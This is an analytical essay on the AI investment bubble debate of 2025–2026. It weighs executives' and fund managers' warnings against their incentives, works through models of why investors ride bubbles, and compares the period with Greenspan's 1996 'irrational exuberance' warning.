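Investors' statements about their own motives are more helpful. According to Ma, many people on Wall Street accepted that the boom would end and wondered only how long to stay invested. People who buy shares expecting the boom to end are counting on selling before it does. Ma does not say how much money they controlled, so it is hard to know how far they had pushed up prices.

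Other analysts saw no cause for alarm. Dan Greenhaus of Solus asked how many canaries "we killed in the coal mine" over three years of false alarms. He had a point about the earlier scares, but Greenwood and colleagues' results would also lead us to expect a run of false alarms before a real crash. Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research told Hof's colleagues that the bubble was letting out a little air, which he considered healthy, but he did not estimate how much was left.

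Before the falls, central bankers discussed AI at length at the European Central Bank's annual meeting in Sintra, Portugal, in the summer of 2026. *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers* (Pearl, 2026) collects their remarks from a Reuters report. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said that the internet had turned out better than anybody imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble". In the formula, B can be large even if a technology produces more cash than anyone expected. Macklem was only comparing AI with the internet, though, and did not say that AI shares were too expensive.

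Kevin Warsh, chairman of the Federal Reserve, was more optimistic and thought the AI revolution had barely begun. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, expected AI to affect financial stability whether it did better or worse than people hoped. If he is right, even large losses at banks and investment funds would not prove there had been a bubble, because AI could cause such losses by ruining older companies they had backed.

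On 4 December traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates by another quarter point the following week. That would raise r and also make borrowing more expensive for speculators, so a further drop in AI shares after the meeting would be just as hard to interpret.

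## How much an executive's bubble warning tells us

Executives know things about their markets that outsiders cannot learn from share prices. Kutylowski and Avoyan can see which customers renew, how hard it is to win new ones and what competitors charge. Founders also hear about other startups' funding rounds from investors and job applicants. But to recognise a bubble, they also need to know how much profit AI companies will make over the next ten years or more, and running one gives them only a small advantage in guessing that.

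The executives' remarks about their own markets are more informative than their opinions about AI as a whole. Kutylowski knew from selling to businesses that many of them were struggling to adopt AI. Amjad Masad of Replit admitted that many coding startups were making less money than before and recalled a time when such companies published their recurring revenue every week, according to Newsio (2025). He had little to gain from drawing attention to a slowdown in Replit's own market.

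A warning is evidence of a bubble only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it without one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of a bubble, and that an executive would warn of one 60% of the time if it existed and 40% of the time if it did not. One warning should then raise the reader's estimate to 60%, and six independent warnings should raise it to about 92%. But executives read the same news, and if the people in Lisbon were partly repeating what they had read about Burry and Altman, six warnings might be hardly stronger evidence than one.

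The same reasoning applies to denials. *AI won’t become a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) points out that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied a long-term bubble soon after OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A president of Microsoft would probably have said that whether or not there was a bubble. His statement that Microsoft had more orders than it could fill was better evidence, because investors could check it against later results.

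### What the speakers stood to gain

A company about to sell shares normally wants investors to be enthusiastic, and DeepL seems to have been preparing for a sale. It had discussed a US listing with advisers and changed its finance chief. Markus Harder left partly because he lacked experience in preparing a listing, according to sources quoted in osna.fm's *DeepL IPO*. According to DeepL, his successor, Martino Cadoni, joined the month of the conference and had played a lead role in the payments company Klarna's New York listing.

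Kutylowski's warning therefore went only slightly against his interest. He did not say that DeepL was overpriced, and he had earlier called its valuation moderate. An investor who agreed that other AI companies were too expensive might have found DeepL more attractive. DeepL also had to compete with large American companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026) describes. It would benefit if investors became less willing to fund other companies' price cuts and hiring.

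Avoyan had a more obvious reason to complain. Suppose investors put a value of $1 billion each on Picsart, with sales of $100 million, and a startup with sales of $2 million. Both can raise $50 million by selling new shares worth about 5% of the company, and both can attract an engineer with $500,000 of shares. Picsart gets no advantage from having 50 times the sales. Avoyan could resent this and still be right about the prices. Picsart had announced no big funding round since 2021, and there is no sign that it was planning another round or a stock market listing when he spoke.

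Francois Chadwick of Cohere told CNBC only that there was demand. Three weeks earlier his chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had said that Cohere hoped to list "soon" and that investors would be excited by a company that worked only on AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025). Cohere was also letting employees sell some of their shares, according to BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale*. Like Cadoni, Chadwick had been through a big listing: he was Uber's acting finance chief when it went public. A finance chief in his position was unlikely to tell a business channel that AI shares were overpriced.

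He was right about demand for Cohere's products, at least. The company's annual recurring revenue grew 165% in the year to September 2026, according to *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (凤凰网, 2026). In October 2026 Cohere was seeking up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (about US$25 billion), with the Canadian government and Nvidia among the investors, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). That would be 3.6 times its September 2025 valuation, so investors would be paying about 37% more for each dollar of recurring revenue. The comparison is rough because Cohere had agreed to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha between the two valuations, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026).

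Of the four executives, David Risher had the least to lose from a crash. Lyft buys AI rather than selling it, and might even benefit if a crash left behind cheap computing power and unemployed engineers. Risher had also worked at Amazon through the crash of 2000, which may be why he expected useful technology to survive a bubble. But running a ride-hailing company gave him no special knowledge of AI startups' sales, and he was probably the least informed of the four.

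### Why the bubble was usually in someone else's business

Most of the executives who saw a bubble thought it was in a part of the industry where they did not work. Laura Chambers of Mozilla, for example, told Edwards that "all these AI browsers", which compete with Mozilla's Firefox, were running at a massive loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Ali Ghodsi of Databricks criticized startups without revenue but was optimistic about agents. He said agents were creating more than 80% of the new databases on his company's platform.

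| Speaker | Own business | Where the speaker saw excess |
|---|---|---|
| Avoyan | Established photo and video software | Startups with little or no revenue |
| Chambers | The Firefox browser | AI companies, including makers of AI browsers |
| Hodjat | IT services for businesses | Developers of large language models |
| Ghodsi | Data software used by agents | Startups without revenue, and AI models |
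| Harburg | Investment | Data centres, more than AI products |

Self-interest could explain this pattern, but so could honest belief, since people tend to choose a business because they think it has good prospects, and they often learn about competitors' weaknesses from customers who have switched. Either way, the executives' combined criticism implies that nearly every part of the AI industry is overpriced, which contradicts their combined reassurance that hardly any of it is.

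### How many people thought there was a bubble

Only three of the six people quoted in CNBC's report called AI overpriced or a bubble without being asked to defend a particular forecast of data centre spending. Six people chosen by reporters cannot represent the industry. Reporters also have good reason to quote an AI executive who criticises AI valuations rather than one who praises them.

Edwards's 12 executives are a little more informative. If three saw a plain bubble and half of the rest saw a good one, seven or eight saw a bubble of some kind. So most of the group probably agreed that there was a bubble but disagreed about whether it was harmful. Even if Edwards had picked the executives at random, three out of 12 would be compatible with a true share of executives who see a plain bubble anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

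Other gatherings that autumn were calmer. At a Fortune conference in Riyadh in October, executives seemed to care little about a possible bubble, although they accepted that some companies might be overvalued (Kahn, 2025, *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?*). More than 300 founders and investors met in San Francisco in the same week as Web Summit, and *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025) found few of them worried about a market meltdown. These audiences were larger, but nobody counted their opinions, and people who think AI is a waste of money are less likely to attend a conference about it.

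Surveys of fund managers are more systematic than an executive's warning. Bank of America asks fund managers every month about the biggest risks to markets. In October 2025, 54% of about 170 managers thought AI shares were in a bubble. If the managers were a random sample, the share among all fund managers could be from about 46% to 62%.

The following month, 45% of managers called an AI bubble the top "tail risk" for markets, a figure repeated in Common Dreams' *Warnings of AI Bubble Grow Louder as Big Investors Dump Nvidia Stock*. A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage, so the figure doesn't measure how many managers believed in a bubble. A manager who saw only a 10% chance of one could still call it the top risk, while a manager who was certain of one might worry more about inflation. In the October survey, more than half of managers believed there was a bubble, but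 only about a third chose it as the top tail risk.

Chief executives seem to have been somewhat less worried than fund managers, though the two results are not directly comparable. At a Yale University summit in June 2025, about 40% of some 150 chief executives were concerned that enthusiasm for AI had led to overinvestment. The Yale survey took place several months before the fund managers' survey, and its question was about how much companies were investing, not about share prices.

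Executives' answers also depend heavily on who asks and how. Kahn reports that in a survey by IBM, which sells AI services, two thirds of 3,500 senior executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa reported "significant productivity gains" from AI. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues a few months later, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity. Differences between the countries and companies explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. If executives disagree this much about their own companies, their opinions about other companies' share prices deserve even more caution.

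### Why investors who see a bubble stay in it

Many fund managers who believed in an AI bubble presumably went on owning AI shares. This does not prove that they were insincere. The economists Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) that it can be rational to hold shares you know to be overpriced. In their model:

1. Prices rise above fundamental value, and professional investors notice this one after another.
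2. No single investor can bring prices down. They collapse only when enough investors have sold.
3. Each investor knows that shares are overpriced, but not how many others noticed earlier.
4. Selling too early means missing further gains, and selling too late means losing money in the crash. So each investor waits for a while after noticing.

Suppose ten funds of equal size notice the overpricing, one each month, and prices collapse once six have sold. If each fund waits a year after noticing, the first sells in month 13 and the sixth in month 18. All ten have noticed by month 10, so the bubble lasts another eight months after that. The four that noticed last are still holding shares when prices collapse.

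Investors decide how long to wait by comparing the gain from staying with the risk of a crash. It pays to stay as long as

h < (g − r)/β

where h is the chance of a crash in a given period, g is the growth in the share price, r is the return on safe bonds over the same period, and β is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. Suppose shares are rising 20% a year, bonds pay 4% and a crash would cost 40%. Staying for another month earns about 1.3 percentage points more than bonds do, so it pays unless the chance of a crash that month is above 3.3%. An investor could thus see a one in three chance of a crash within a year and still hold on.

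In the model, a public warning can matter even if it contains no new information. Investors who privately think shares are too expensive may all treat the same news story as a signal to sell. If too few sell, prices recover, and the others learn they can safely wait longer. The Lisbon interviews appeared during a week of falling technology shares, but the Nasdaq went on to set records in 2026.

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found similar behaviour during the internet boom. They examined the American shares that hedge funds reported owning between 1998 and 2000. The funds held more of their money in technology shares than the market as a whole did, which let them capture much of the rise. They also avoided much of the decline by selling many individual shares before those shares fell. This suggests that they recognised the bubble and chose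 to profit from it, though a skilful manager could have earned the same results without thinking of it as a bubble.

Staying out of the bubble was risky too. Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, avoided the most expensive technology shares, which he correctly believed were overpriced. Its clients withdrew their money while those shares kept rising, and in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the funds.

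Riding a bubble is harder with startups because a venture fund usually cannot sell until the company lists or finds a buyer. Sceptics have no practical way to bet against a private company, so its price reflects mainly the opinions of the most enthusiastic investors. Two venture investors, Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures and Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, openly accepted the risk. In December 2025 they conceded that there might be a bubble but also called bubbles good for innovation (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Top AI investors say maybe it’s a bubble*).

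Companies that build data centres have a different motive, because they do not plan to resell them. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that investing too little was a far greater risk for Alphabet than investing too much. The company would waste some money if AI proved less useful than expected, but it could lose its main business if it held back and AI proved very useful.

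### Greenspan's warning of December 1996

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the most famous bubble warning of the internet era on 5 December 1996. He asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. Share prices fell around the world the next day but soon recovered. The Nasdaq then rose for more than three years.

| Index | On the day of the speech | Peak, March 2000 | Low, October 2002 |
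|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | about 1,300 | 5,049 | 1,114 |
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 |

The Nasdaq nearly quadrupled after the speech, then fell to about 14% below its level on the day of the speech. The S&P 500 was still about 4% above its level that day when it reached its low in October 2002. An investor who sold the S&P 500 after the speech and bought short-term government bonds would have earned roughly 25% by October 2002, more than those who held on. But that investor would have been far behind in March 2000, and few people have the patience to wait almost six years to come out ahead.

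Greenspan had better information about the economy than any startup founder, but his warning was still useless for deciding when to sell. If AI shares peaked as long after the Lisbon interviews as the market did after his warning, they would peak in February 2029. The lack of a crash by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the warnings, and it is hard to see what would count against a warning with no date.

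Solomon of Goldman Sachs predicted a drop of 10% to 20% within one to two years, and the Nasdaq fell by about that much in the autumn of 2026. But share indexes have often fallen by 10% every year or two, so he could easily have been right without any insight into AI. Yann LeCun's warning in June 2026 was more useful because it depended on a condition people can check, namely whether AI companies cut their costs fast enough.

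Greenspan's successors have also disagreed with such warnings. Kahn reports that Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve in October 2025, said the AI boom differed from the internet boom because its leading companies were profitable. Nvidia and Microsoft were, but most of the startups that worried Avoyan were not.

### What insiders said from 2025 to 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave his warning to a small group of reporters over dinner in San Francisco in August 2025. He said that in a bubble, "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth", according to Creative Collaboration's *Business and AI leaders are getting nervous about a bubble* (2025). He thought investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that AI was the most important development in a very long time.

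OpenAI acted as if money would remain available. Altman told the same reporters that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and in October its current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. A warning from the market leader may also hurt smaller competitors more than the leader itself, since nervous investors tend to prefer the company they know best. By late November, business leaders openly disagreed. Bill Gates agreed with Altman, while Mark Cuban saw no similarity to the internet bubble and Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the concerns, according to newscontroller's *The AI bubble debate* (2025).

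In a BBC interview published on 18 November 2025, a week after the Lisbon interviews, Pichai said the boom was rational but had "elements of irrationality". He also said that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if a bubble burst. Alphabet then planned to more than double its capital spending in 2026. Spending more despite the warning is consistent with what he had told analysts in 2024, since a company can expect a crash and still fear falling behind.

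Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive of Klarna, was more specific that week. Common Dreams reports that he told the Financial Times he was nervous about the size of data centre investments, because companies such as DeepSeek were finding ways to run AI with less computing power. He thought OpenAI could be very successful. Like Risher, he runs a company that buys AI and would gain from lower prices.

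In February 2026 Web Summit Qatar held a panel called "Is the AI bubble about to burst?". The three investors on the panel saw overpricing in places but did not expect a crash soon, according to Gulf Times. Anand Chandrasekaran of Celesta Capital argued that customers were already using the new data centres, unlike much of the fibre laid in the 1990s. Rajeev Dham, a colleague of Gao's at Sapphire Ventures, saw "a lot of room to run". Tala Al Jabri of Wyld VC thought that some famous companies' valuations were inflated and drew attention away from smaller companies, which is nearly the reverse of Avoyan's complaint. All three invest in startups for a living, so their confidence, like Smith's, is unsurprising.

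The discussion had become more anxious by the time Web Summit returned to Lisbon in November 2026. Speakers on the last day warned that public debt markets could trigger the next financial crisis, according to Euronews' *Huang's exit, AI bubble and financial crisis fears in focus* (2026). That is a different danger from overpriced startups, although a debt crisis would make it harder for AI companies to borrow. *Web Summit mostra que a era do entusiasmo pela IA acabou* (Teixeira Alves, 2026) reports that conversations centred on whether AI investment could be sustained, and that companies faced pressure to prove it was profitable. The article relies on an analysis by SoftwareOne, which sells software and cloud services and recommends that businesses modernise their systems.

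None of the executives CNBC interviewed in 2025 is known to have withdrawn their remarks. In September 2026, after DeepL had cut a quarter of its jobs, Kutylowski said that being private had a "lot of advantages" at the time, according to Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026). His comment fits his earlier doubts about valuations, but the chief executive of an unlisted company has good reason to praise staying private. Cohere had not listed either, a year after Gomez said it hoped to do so soon, and had found private investors willing to pay a much higher price.
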